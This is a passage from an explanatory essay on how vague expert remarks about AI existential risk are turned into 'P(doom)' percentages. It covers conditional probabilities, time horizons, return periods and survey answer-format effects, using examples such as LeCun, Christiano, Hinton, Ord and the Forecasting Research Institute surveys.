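| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "Worth researching really carefully" | >0% |

LeCun's comparison sets an upper limit that depends on the estimate used for asteroids. Ord's estimate is 1 in 1,000,000 by 2120, or 0.0001%. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's is 0.00013% over 100 years. The table's 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, is 100 times Ord's estimate and about 77 times Pamlin and Armstrong's. It is the same as Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes.

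A longer period would close the gap. If the risk from asteroids stays constant and is this small, it grows almost in proportion to time, so the period needed to reach 0.01% is

100 years × 0.01/0.0001 = 10,000 years

on Ord's estimate, and about 7,700 years on Pamlin and Armstrong's. Even if Ord's figure is three times too low, the period is still about 3,300 years. LeCun was surely not talking about AI over thousands of years.

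Choosing a broader event doesn't explain the 0.01% figure either. Both asteroid estimates cover more than extinction, since Pamlin and Armstrong include a collapse of civilisation without recovery and Ord includes every kind of existential catastrophe. "Wiping us out" is narrower, so its probability should be lower. LeCun may have given 0.01% on some other occasion, but it can't have come from the asteroid comparison if the asteroid estimates are roughly right.

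The entry isn't necessarily false, because anything below 0.0001% is also below 0.01%. But it could be false if LeCun thought asteroids were much more dangerous than Ord does. Few people know the estimates for asteroids, and someone who guessed 1 in 1,000 could sincerely say that AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out while believing the risk from AI was 1 in 2,000. LeCun's remark ranks AI below asteroids but doesn't include his estimate for asteroids, which any percentage for AI would depend on.

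Booch's comparison is easier to convert into a number, although the result is harder to believe. If "a corner" means one eighth of the room, and each oxygen molecule has an independent one-in-eight chance of being there, the chance that ten molecules are all there at once is 1 in 8¹⁰, or about one in a billion. An ordinary room contains more than 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. The probability that all of them are in the corner, written as a decimal, would begin with roughly 10²⁶ zeros, so "about 0%" is an accurate conversion.

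Taken literally, the oxygen comparison would make Booch more confident than anyone else in the table except the investor Marc Andreessen, whose entry is exactly 0%. He would have to be more certain about the future of AI than anyone can be that they have understood a question correctly. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that he was wrong about AI would be far larger than the chance in his comparison. He was almost certainly using the oxygen as a colourful way to say "no", as people do with "one in a million". If so, "about 0%" is a fair summary of his attitude, but nobody can tell whether he would have accepted 0.1% if pressed.

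### What "more than 0%" leaves open

The entry ">0%" is a more cautious conversion. It attributes nothing to Altman or Hassabis that they wouldn't accept, but it excludes only zero, so it applies equally to someone whose estimate is 0.001% and someone whose estimate is 99%.

The same symbol is much more informative in the table's entry for Yudkowsky, ">95%", which places his estimate in the top twentieth of the scale. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on how people express uncertainty, observes that readers can take qualifiers like "more than" either as a statement of knowledge or as an admission of ignorance. ">95%" is mostly a statement of knowledge, while ">0%" is almost entirely an admission of ignorance. Converting each entry to the middle of its permitted range would give a tolerable 97.5% for Yudkowsky, but it would also give 50% for Altman, whose entry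 excludes only zero.

Readers of the table are more likely to make the opposite mistake and take ">0%" to mean "barely above zero", because it sits in a column of numbers. A journalist sorting the entries would probably put Altman and Hassabis next to LeCun, though neither man's remark supports that.

Their remarks are about what to do, and whether a risk is worth researching depends on the size of the loss as well as the probability. Suppose research costs $10 billion and would reduce the risk by a tenth. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and that preventing each death is worth $1 million. The research is worth its cost if the probability p satisfies

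p × 0.1 × $8,000,000,000,000,000 > $10,000,000,000

which means any p above 0.00125%, or 1 in 80,000. The inputs are invented, but others would also give a low threshold when the loss is this large. Someone could therefore call the risk "worth researching really carefully" at 1 in 50,000 or at 1 in 2.

"Cannot rule out" literally means "more than 0%". On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra would reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* has a separate category for statements that only mention that uncertainty exists. One of its examples is from a court document in which the judge "cannot be sure" when somebody learned of an arrest. Neither the judge's phrase nor OpenAI's implies a percentage.

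In ordinary conversation, "I can't rule it out" often suggests a remote possibility. In a safety assessment, it can mean the tests weren't good enough to show that a danger is absent, which can be true whether the danger is improbable or nearly certain. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the critical level. One outcome doesn't show what probability the company had in mind in August, but anyone who had converted "cannot rule out" to 1% or 2% would have had little basis for that figure.

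### The range Karnofsky could sympathise with

Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, appears in the same table at 10–90%. The range comes from his August 2022 essay on what might happen if transformative AI arrived very soon. He wrote that he didn't have "much sympathy" for anyone highly confident that AI would or would not take over in that scenario, by which he meant anyone who put the probability below 10% or above 90%.

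Karnofsky was judging other people's confidence. He thought the evidence was too weak to justify an extreme view, but his own probability could still have been 15%, 50% or 85%. Similarly, an economist might say that nobody should be sure whether there will be a recession next year, and still have a definite forecast.

Karnofsky's statement implies that his own probability was between 10% and 90%, since he had little sympathy for views outside that range. So the entry can be defended as a pair of limits, but most readers will take it as a description of how uncertain he was. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* treats an expert's "less than 5%" as a range of 0% to 5%. The expert is judging that if they had more time to work out a more precise probability, it would fall within that range. Karnofsky, though, may already have had a more precise probability that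 he didn't state.

The table gives the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike the same entry as Karnofsky, 10–90%, and nothing suggests that Leike was describing anyone's view but his own. A reader who compared the two entries would conclude that the two men agree. Using the midpoint would be worse, because it would turn Karnofsky's complaint about overconfidence into a P(doom) of 50%, which he didn't give in that passage.

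### Tolerances, targets and conventions

Some probabilities describe the most risk that somebody would accept. Martin Hellman's figure of 1 in 100,000,000 per year for nuclear war, quoted earlier, is one of these. Listing it among estimates as "Hellman, 0.000001% per year" would wrongly suggest that Hellman, who has spent years warning about nuclear war, considers it almost impossible.

A target is similar to a tolerance. If a specification requires that a rocket fail no more than once in 100,000 launches, the number describes what the engineers have to achieve. Unlike a tolerance or target, an estimate of the risk should go up after an accident. The target could stay the same, and the accident would show that the rocket probably hadn't met it.

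A tolerance can still provide some evidence about an estimate. Someone who promises to cancel an experiment if the risk of disaster exceeds one in a million, and then goes ahead, presumably believes the risk is lower. But one in a million is only an upper limit on their estimate, and this inference assumes they kept the promise.

Other numbers come from statistical convention. Aird lists 5% for the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who published an argument in 1993 about how long humanity is likely to last. The event is that humanity either ends within 5,100 years or lasts more than 7.8 million. Gott's argument assumes that we are living at a random point in humanity's history. There is then a 95% chance that we are not in the first 2.5% or the last 2.5% of it. If humanity is about 200,000 years old and we are 97.5% of the way through, the time left is

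200,000 × 2.5/97.5 ≈ 5,100 years

and if we are only 2.5% of the way through, it is 200,000 × 97.5/2.5, or 7.8 million years.

The 5% is what remains outside a 95% interval, a common choice in statistics. With a 50% interval, the same argument would have given a range of about 67,000 to 600,000 years, and the entry would have been 50%. Half of the 5% covers the possibility that humanity lasts an extraordinarily long time. Only the other 2.5% is for extinction, spread over 5,100 years. Aird's description of the event makes this clear, but the percentage is in the same column as Ord's 17%.

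Aird left out the number in the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, because it "was not actually meant as an estimate", but he included James Fodor's figures. The distinction seems sound, since Fodor's numbers were at least his own opinion of the risk, even if he held it loosely.

### Why convert them at all?

A compiler could avoid all these problems by listing only people who gave a number and clearly meant it, but this would distort the list in another way. It would exclude LeCun and Booch, two of the four people in the P(doom) table with entries below 1%. People who think a risk is negligible have less reason to work out its probability, so listing only careful numbers will tend to leave out the sceptics. The average of the list would then rise even though nobody had changed their mind.

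A rough estimate is also enough for some purposes. LeCun's asteroid remark might convert to an upper limit of 0.01%, 0.0001% or even 1%, but any plausible limit would be far below Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95%. Leaving the cell beside LeCun's name empty would hide one of the clearest disagreements in the field.

People can disagree without realising it when nobody asks for numbers, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did over "a serious possibility". In October 2005, ahead of a meeting about avian flu, researchers asked public health and technology experts for the probability that the virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that describes the survey, argues for being this explicit. It says that without stated levels of confidence to compare with what happens, nobody can tell experts who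 know how much they know from experts whose confidence should be discounted. Two of the researchers, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, had shown the problems with 50% as an answer but still thought it worth asking for percentages.

The argument from checking is weaker for catastrophes. Anyone could compare the flu forecasts with events after three years, but an estimate of extinction by 2100 can't be scored in the same way, and nobody will be left to score it if extinction happens. The argument from hidden disagreement doesn't depend on checking, so it applies to extinction as well as to flu.

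Some of the converted remarks indicate a position on the scale much better than others. A comparison with asteroids puts LeCun near the bottom, and "no better than fifty-fifty" puts Rees in the upper half, provided that the event is a setback to civilisation. ">0%" separates Altman and Hassabis only from people who put the risk at exactly zero. A reader learns more about Altman's view from "big enough to take seriously".

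## Which event, over what period, on what condition

People who repeat a percentage often change what it is the chance of. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, told the podcast Bankless that there was maybe "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. Fortune (2023) printed this next to another estimate from the interview, a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* includes only the 50% figure.

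Most readers of that headline would probably picture everyone dying, and Christiano's lower estimate is a much better guide to the chance of that. He explained what he meant in a post the same week, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his breakdown. "Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
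| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that people build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% everything else |

The 50% is the figure in the last row, rounded. Only about half of the takeover probability comes from outcomes in which most people die within ten years, and the final 15% doesn't require a takeover or mass death.

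The online table of P(doom) values in the previous section lists Christiano at 50%. A note explains that he meant irreversible damage to humanity's future, and gives about 20% each for AI takeover and human extinction. The note is more precise than the headline figure, but it also changes an event, because Christiano gave the second 20% for most humans (more than half) dying, not for extinction. He also told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, so rounding his 46% to 50% matters far less than changing the event.

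The choice of event can change who counts as a pessimist. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. A commenter on Christiano's post gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. The commenter would look five times as worried as Buterin in a list of P(doom) values, but they nearly agree on extinction by 2050.

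### "Really, really badly"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave his best-known estimate when an interviewer asked for his P(doom) at a conference in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said that he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios defines P(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei didn't mention that definition in his answer.

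Other reporters interpreted the 25% differently. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns 25 percent chance AI threatens job losses* described it as the chance of AI "dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to include threats to societal systems and badly misused AI, both of which people could survive.

Amodei also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a merely disappointing future. He was probably dividing the future roughly into good and bad, in which case the 25% could cover outcomes much milder than extinction, but he may expect one extreme or the other.

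A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Amodei's 25% beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction and Elon Musk's "as high as 20%". Amodei's figure is the highest of the three, but it is for bad outcomes in general, and he didn't say what share of them involve mass death. If the share were the same as Christiano's (20 out of 46), Amodei's chance of mass death would be about 11%, near the bottom of Hinton's range.

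### If it gets built

The same table lists Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, at 50%. His estimate assumes that somebody creates superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. To get the chance of catastrophe without that assumption, a compiler needs two more probabilities. If D is the catastrophe and C is the condition, then

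P(D) = P(C) × P(D given C) + P(not C) × P(D given not C)

If the catastrophe can't happen without superintelligence, its overall probability is the probability of superintelligence multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given superintelligence. Irving's conditional 50% then becomes 45% for someone who thinks superintelligence is 90% likely, and 25% for someone who thinks it is 50% likely. A compiler who doesn't know Irving's own probability for superintelligence can't calculate Irving's overall probability of catastrophe.

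Toby Ord's estimate for AI shows the difference between the two kinds of number. He explains his starting point in an extract from *The Precipice*, Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*. It cites a 2016 survey in which leading researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In the book he takes roughly one in two as the chance of such AI in the coming century. His estimate of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI is 10%, so the chance of catastrophe once the AI exists must be about 20%:

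0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Somebody who quotes the 20% as Ord's P(doom) doubles his estimate. Somebody who takes the 10% to be conditional, and multiplies it by one half again, gets 5% and halves it. In the table Ord's 10% is a fifth of Irving's 50%, but on the assumption that the AI gets built, the gap is 20% against 50%. (The comparison is still loose, since AI that outperforms workers need not be superintelligent.)

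The split also shows which opinion has changed when an estimate moves. A reader who accepts Ord's 20% but thinks such AI is 95% likely this century would put the risk at 19%. That is nearly double Ord's total of 10%, although the reader considers the technology no more dangerous than he did.

Ord's estimates also depend on how people respond. He wrote that they allow for humanity making substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove in time. Two bullets in six chambers give a risk of 1 in 3, and one bullet gives the 1 in 6 he published. "We are heading for a one-in-three risk" and "the risk is one in six" could therefore both be fair reports of Ord's view.

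Christiano has a second 50% estimate that depends on a condition of this kind. In the discussion below his post, he said that if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover by AI that people build, the probability of one would be about 50%, compared with his actual estimate of 15%. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought the eventual risk might be 80–90%. He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, because companies would do some of the work just to make a good product. Someone who searched his writing for "50%" could therefore find two estimates that differ in both event and condition.

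Some people estimate the risk under a condition but deliberately don't estimate how likely the condition is. One commenter gave a probability of over 95% that things would go badly if governance was absent or ineffective, but hesitated to put a firm number on the chance of governance failing in this way. If governance has an even chance of succeeding, and success removes the danger, the total is about 48%. Listing this person at "95%+" would omit the condition, whose probability they found harder to estimate.

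### How Bengio reached 20%

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, said in 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

Multiplying the two gives more than he said:

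0.5 × (more than 0.5) = more than 0.25

Either Bengio rounded down or there is another factor of at most 0.8. If the second input was 60%, the product is 30% and the missing factor is two thirds. A plausible candidate is the chance that a large-scale attack ends in catastrophe, since some attacks would fail, but this is a guess. The words "around, like" also suggest that he meant the total as a rough estimate.

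The inputs also leave the period unclear. The decade applies to the arrival of human-level AI, and the catastrophe could come later. The calculation leaves out AI that takes longer than ten years to arrive. If human-level AI were certain to arrive eventually and equally dangerous whenever it came, the factor of 0.5 would become 1, and the same reasoning would give 40%. If a compiler writes "Bengio, 20%" without a period, readers may take it as his estimate for all time, although it counts only AI that arrives within ten years.

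### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has two values in the table, over 50% and 10–20%, both from one answer he gave in 2024. He said he thought the existential threat was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was less. After taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he considered 10–20% plausible.

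The higher number is Hinton's independent impression, which is what he concludes from the evidence and arguments as he sees them. The lower one is his all-things-considered estimate, which also treats other informed people's disagreement as evidence. He can consistently hold both, just as someone who splits a restaurant bill and gets a different total from their four friends can think their own sum looks right but also think the friends are probably right.

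A weighted average shows how far Hinton may have moved. If his own view was 50%, the others' average was 5%, and he gave his own view a weight w, then

0.5w + 0.05(1 − w) = his final estimate

A final estimate of 10% implies a weight of 11% on his own view, and 20% implies 33%. The 5% is only an illustration, but it was also the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Each number is right for a different purpose. A politician who wants Hinton's best advice should use 10–20%, because Hinton has already lowered his estimate to account for other people's opinions. Someone averaging many experts should prefer independent impressions, since otherwise the same opinions count more than once. Suppose one researcher's independent impression is 50% and four others' are 5%. Their average is 14%. If only the pessimist defers to the group and says 14%, the average falls to 6.8%, although nobody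 has learnt anything new about AI. If all five defer and say 14%, the average is right again, but they appear to have reached the same answer independently.

Aird warns at the top of his database that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many estimators had probably seen one another's. He notes that Rohin Shah described a similar estimate elsewhere as his opinion "before updating on other people's views". Most estimators don't say whether their numbers are from before or after such updating.

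People can quote whichever of Hinton's numbers suits their point. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, a list of references for a video, quotes only his "more than 50%". News reports usually use only the 10–20%, often as the chance of human extinction, although in the 2024 answer he spoke of "the existential threat". The Conversation reports the 10–20% as the chance of extinction within the next three decades, while the list in Axios gives no period.

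### Converting between periods

PauseAI, a campaign group that keeps its own list of P(doom) values, acknowledges that people often don't specify the time horizon, which makes comparing "a bit difficult". When they do specify it, two formulas can put the estimates on a common scale. Let p be the probability over n years and r the probability in any one year. To get through n years, humanity has to get through each of them, so the chance of doing so is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore

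p = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

and, going the other way,

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

To go straight from n years to m years, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^(m/n).

Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives a good estimate of the total risk only when the result is small. A risk of 0.01% a year is almost exactly 1% over a century. A risk of 1% a year is 63% over a century, not 100%, because each year's 1% applies only to futures that haven't already had a catastrophe.

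In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios wrote that influential figures had echoed his position for years, and gave Hinton's 10–20% as the first example. But if Hinton's number covers thirty years and the risk is the same every year, his yearly risk is between 0.35% and 0.74%. Hubinger's is more than 1.05%, which over thirty years adds up to more than 27%, above the top of Hinton's range.

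The same probability of catastrophe by a fixed date implies a higher annual risk the later the estimate. The 2008 conference survey gave a median of 19% for extinction before 2100, which was then 92 years away. That works out at 0.23% a year. An estimate of 19% in 2026 would cover only 74 years, which works out at 0.28% a year.

### "Once in 100 years"

Scientists who study floods, earthquakes and asteroids often give a return period instead of a probability. A return period of 100 years means that the event happens once every 100 years on average. If the yearly probability is constant, it is 1/100, and the formula above gives the chance of at least one event over any longer period:

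| Return period | In 1 year | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

A "once in 100 years" flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, though the phrase sounds like a timetable. If the risk is constant, there is a 37% chance of no such flood in a century and a 26% chance of two or more. Even if one happened last year, the chance this year is still 1%. The average wait is 100 years, but there is an even chance of a flood within about 69 years, because a few very long waits raise the average.

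Return periods are easy to confuse with one-in-X statements. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is 1 in 1,000 over a century, which is equivalent to a return period of about 100,000 years. A "once in 1,000 years" event has a 9.5% chance of happening in a century, which is 95 times Ord's estimate.

Aird said he had seen return periods among published estimates but didn't believe any were in his database. The main reason was that they usually described something like an asteroid impact of a certain size, which might not cause an existential catastrophe. Converting "once in 500,000 years" correctly would have given him only the chance of an impact, and he would also have needed the chance that such an impact ends civilisation. A return period makes little sense for extinction itself, since a species can go extinct only once.

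### When the risk isn't constant

The added columns in the May 2020 copy of Aird's database use these formulas to turn Leslie's 30% over 500 years and Rees's 50% over 97 years into risks per century:

Leslie: 1 − (1 − 0.3)^(100/500) = 6.89%

Rees: 1 − (1 − 0.5)^(100/97) = 51.06%

Both sums are correct. (Another column gives each estimate a quality weighting, with 10 for the 2008 conference and 1 for most others, but the averages at the bottom don't use it.)

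The formulas assume that the risk is the same every year, but neither Leslie nor Rees said that it was. Leslie could have thought that nearly all the danger lay in the next hundred years, before people settled other planets. Then his risk for this century would be close to 30%. If he thought the worst dangers were technologies of the distant future, it could be close to 0%. Under the more moderate assumption that the danger halves each century (meaning that the exponent in the survival formula halves), the first century's risk is about 16.8%, more than double the figure in the spreadsheet. Assuming a constant risk hardly affects Rees's estimate, because converting it from 97 years to 100 adds only three years.

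The assumption has the opposite effect on the estimate from Willard Wells, who gave 0.3–0.4% as the annual probability of extinction as of 2009. The added columns convert this to 29.57% per century. "As of 2009" suggests that Wells expected the rate to change, and most of the century figure comes from the compiler's assumption that it stays constant for a hundred years. The columns give 18.14% for the astronomer Fergus Simpson, but he made that assumption himself when he wrote that a risk of 0.2% per year was a good approximation for the coming century.

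Few people who estimate the risk from AI think it is constant. If it were, Ord's 10% over a century would be 0.105% in every year, including 2020, when AI was nowhere near outperforming people at every task. Ord argues that the danger comes after AI reaches that level, which implies almost no risk in the early years and much more later.

Christiano's 46% shows how badly the conversion can fail. It covers the ten years after powerful AI, so the formula gives a yearly risk of about 6%. Extended to a century, this becomes

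1 − (1 − 0.46)^(100/10) = 99.8%

Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability falls within ten years of building powerful AI, so a takeover is much less likely in the ninety years after that. Because the period starts whenever powerful AI is built, turning his estimate into a risk by 2100 would require his probabilities for when powerful AI arrives, as well as some allowance for the decade after it.

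### Percentages that aren't probabilities

Some of the percentages in Aird's database are expected losses. Dave Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a disaster, estimated the "reduction in far future potential per year" from full-scale nuclear war at about 0.29%. Aird explains that Denkenberger multiplied the yearly probability of war by the estimated damage to the long-term future. The result could come from a 1% chance of a war that destroys 29% of that potential, or from a 0.29% chance of a war that destroys all of it. Entering 0.29% as the yearly probability of extinction would be right only in the second case.

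A difference between two percentages can be ambiguous too. Ord guessed that existential risk over the next century would fall by between 0.1% and 1% if climate change weren't an issue. Aird recorded this as percentage points. Ord could also have meant 0.1–1% of his total risk of about 17%, which would be 0.017–0.17 points. Aird rejected that reading because Ord had put the risk from climate change as a direct cause at 0.1% and said it was a bigger danger as a contributor to other risks.

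In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, published a more consequential mix-up in *Introducing LEAP*, a post on early results from a panel of more than 300 AI experts. The post originally reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels, finds new cures for cancer on its own and does years of research in days or weeks.

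Survey respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore a forecast of a vote share, not the probability of the scenario. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

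The two quantities can be far apart even for someone who reasons perfectly. Let q be an expert's probability that progress really is rapid. Suppose the expert expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it is, and a share b to choose it if it isn't. The average share to expect is

s = qa + (1 − q)b

If q is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%, this gives 36%. With the same a and b, an expert who answers 23% must have a q of only about 4%:

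q = (0.23 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.043

The answer equals the probability for every value of q only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which the institute used, it is the average share, 36%. Under absolute error, it would be the median, 20%, because the expert thinks there is a 77% chance of that share.

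The wording "best matching" also matters. Respondents had only three scenarios to choose from, so a panellist could vote for "rapid" when events had fallen somewhat short of it, as long as "moderate" was further off. One of the report's authors agreed early on to add this qualification, but still thought it reasonable to present the results as probabilities.

The authors had good reasons for asking about the panel. People in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The institute can therefore score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. Asking what the other experts will choose also draws useful information from an expert who will choose "rapid" whatever happens. The authors added that this was one question in a long report, and that several kinds of evidence supported its main findings. These points justify asking the question, but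 not calling the answer a 23% chance. A separate question about each expert's own probability would have supplied the missing figure.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the post, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but not necessarily how respondents understood it. At least one, a skilled forecaster, said afterwards that he had misread it. If many others gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original wording may have been closer to what they meant. An automatic summary in the comments under *Introducing LEAP* still gives the result as "a 23% chance".

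## When the answer format makes the number

For a 2023 report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. It then showed the same group the probabilities of some other events, several of them very rare, and asked again, this time for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million.

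The conversions described so far happened after someone gave an estimate. Survey respondents have to convert before they answer, turning a rough sense of how likely something is into the kind of number the form accepts, so nobody else sees what they started with.

### Two answers from one sample

The institute wanted to compare the public's answers with those from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and experts on particular risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause. The first row below shows these medians with the public's two answers, and the second row shows the figures for extinction caused by AI.

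| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, as a percentage | Public, as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the survey in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Because the public's percentages fell neatly between those of the two expert groups, he first wondered whether the tournament had taught the institute anything it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

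In the follow-up, respondents first saw ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in X for each risk.

Since 5% is 1 in 20, the median for extinction fell by a factor of

15,000,000/20 = 750,000

and the median for extinction caused by AI, which had been 1 in 50, fell by a factor of 600,000. Estimates of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, also came out much lower.

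Differences this large would change almost any decision that used the numbers. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 267.

### Three explanations for the drop

The simplest explanation is that people tend to answer between 1 and 99 when given a percentage box. They mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where both sides have a real chance, and "1 in a million" used for lotteries. To enter the median answer given as odds in a percentage box, a respondent would have had to type 0.0000067%, which few people would think of doing. Schneider and colleagues advised people who present risks to use frequencies for probabilities below 1%, but respondents have the same trouble with decimals.

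Karger told a story that fits this explanation. As he paraphrased it, a New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. That is one and a half times the estimate for AI from Toby Ord, who wrote a book to warn people about such risks. Khan may have considered 15% low for such a risk, or she may have picked a number that sounds low on a scale of 0 to 100.

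The examples could equally be to blame. A list that runs down to 1 in 10 million suggests that answers of that size are sensible, and both of the public's medians were within a factor of three of the presidential example. Psychologists call this anchoring, when people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. The institute later gave members of the public a list without the rarest events. Karger said that several of them chose the lowest probability on whatever list they got.

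Anchoring can also raise an answer or make it more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her the figure for lightning, 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the answer at around 1 in 50,000, so the example cut her error from a factor of more than 20 to a factor of less than 1.5. He cautioned that nobody knew whether examples help on average.

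A third possibility is that many respondents had no number in mind. They may have thought extinction was possible but very unlikely, and picked the answer that seemed to mean "very unlikely", which is around 1% to 5% in a percentage box and the last line in a list of examples. Karger said that the people who chose the lowest probability might be badly calibrated, or might only have meant that the risk was very low. Yann LeCun similarly used a comparison with an asteroid to convey that he thought the risk was very low.

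The two medians can't both reflect a settled view of how the risk of extinction compares with that of being killed by lightning. A 5% chance is 15,000 times the lifetime risk of being killed by lightning, and 1 in 15 million is one-fiftieth of that risk. Asking respondents which event was more likely would have shown, without requiring any numbers from them, which of their answers was closer to what they believed.

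The last of these explanations is the most persuasive for the people who always chose the bottom line of the list, because their answers changed when the list did. But Karger spoke of "several" such people, and so few can't move the median of a large sample by a factor of 750,000. The others may have been responding to the format, the examples or both.

### The experiment that would separate them

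The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it tried only two of the four possible combinations:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not tried |
| "1 in X" | not tried | 1 in 15 million |

A drop of this size is easiest to split up in powers of ten. Let f be the number of tenfold steps due to the format alone, e the number due to the examples alone, and c any extra effect of combining them. Then

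f + e + c = log₁₀(750,000) ≈ 5.9

Any three numbers that add up to 5.9 fit the result. The format could account for five of the steps and the examples for less than one, or the other way round. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critique of one of the institute's later studies, says that the wording of a question changed the estimates by a factor of 750,000. That attributes the whole drop to the wording, although the examples may have caused most of it.

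Filling the two empty cells would separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. If people who see the rare events but answer in percentages still say about 5%, the examples have little effect by themselves. If people who get a bare "1 in X" format say about 1 in 15 million, the format alone is enough to produce the low estimate. The researchers would also need to assign different people to each cell at random. In the original survey the same people answered twice, and someone who is asked again, this time with a list of helpful examples, may conclude that their first answer was wrong.

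Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed almost exactly this experiment in 2023. One expected the "1 in X" format to lower the estimates even with minimal examples, because 0.1% feels low and one in a thousand feels high. People would then have to give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format to convey that a risk feels equally small. This fits the finding mentioned earlier that people tend to see more risk in "1 in 20" than in "5%". But that difference is fairly modest, and it would have to be enormous to explain much of a 750,000-fold drop.

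Another reader suspected the examples and suggested testing whether their rarity matters more than the way they are written. One group would see the original events as percentages (50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the newborn president). Another group would see more common events, such as a die landing on five or a person dying in a car accident, written as "1 in X".

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's request for advice on future tournaments, lists better ways of obtaining low-probability forecasts among five topics for further research. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by September 2024 the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on the subject. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether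 this would hold up.

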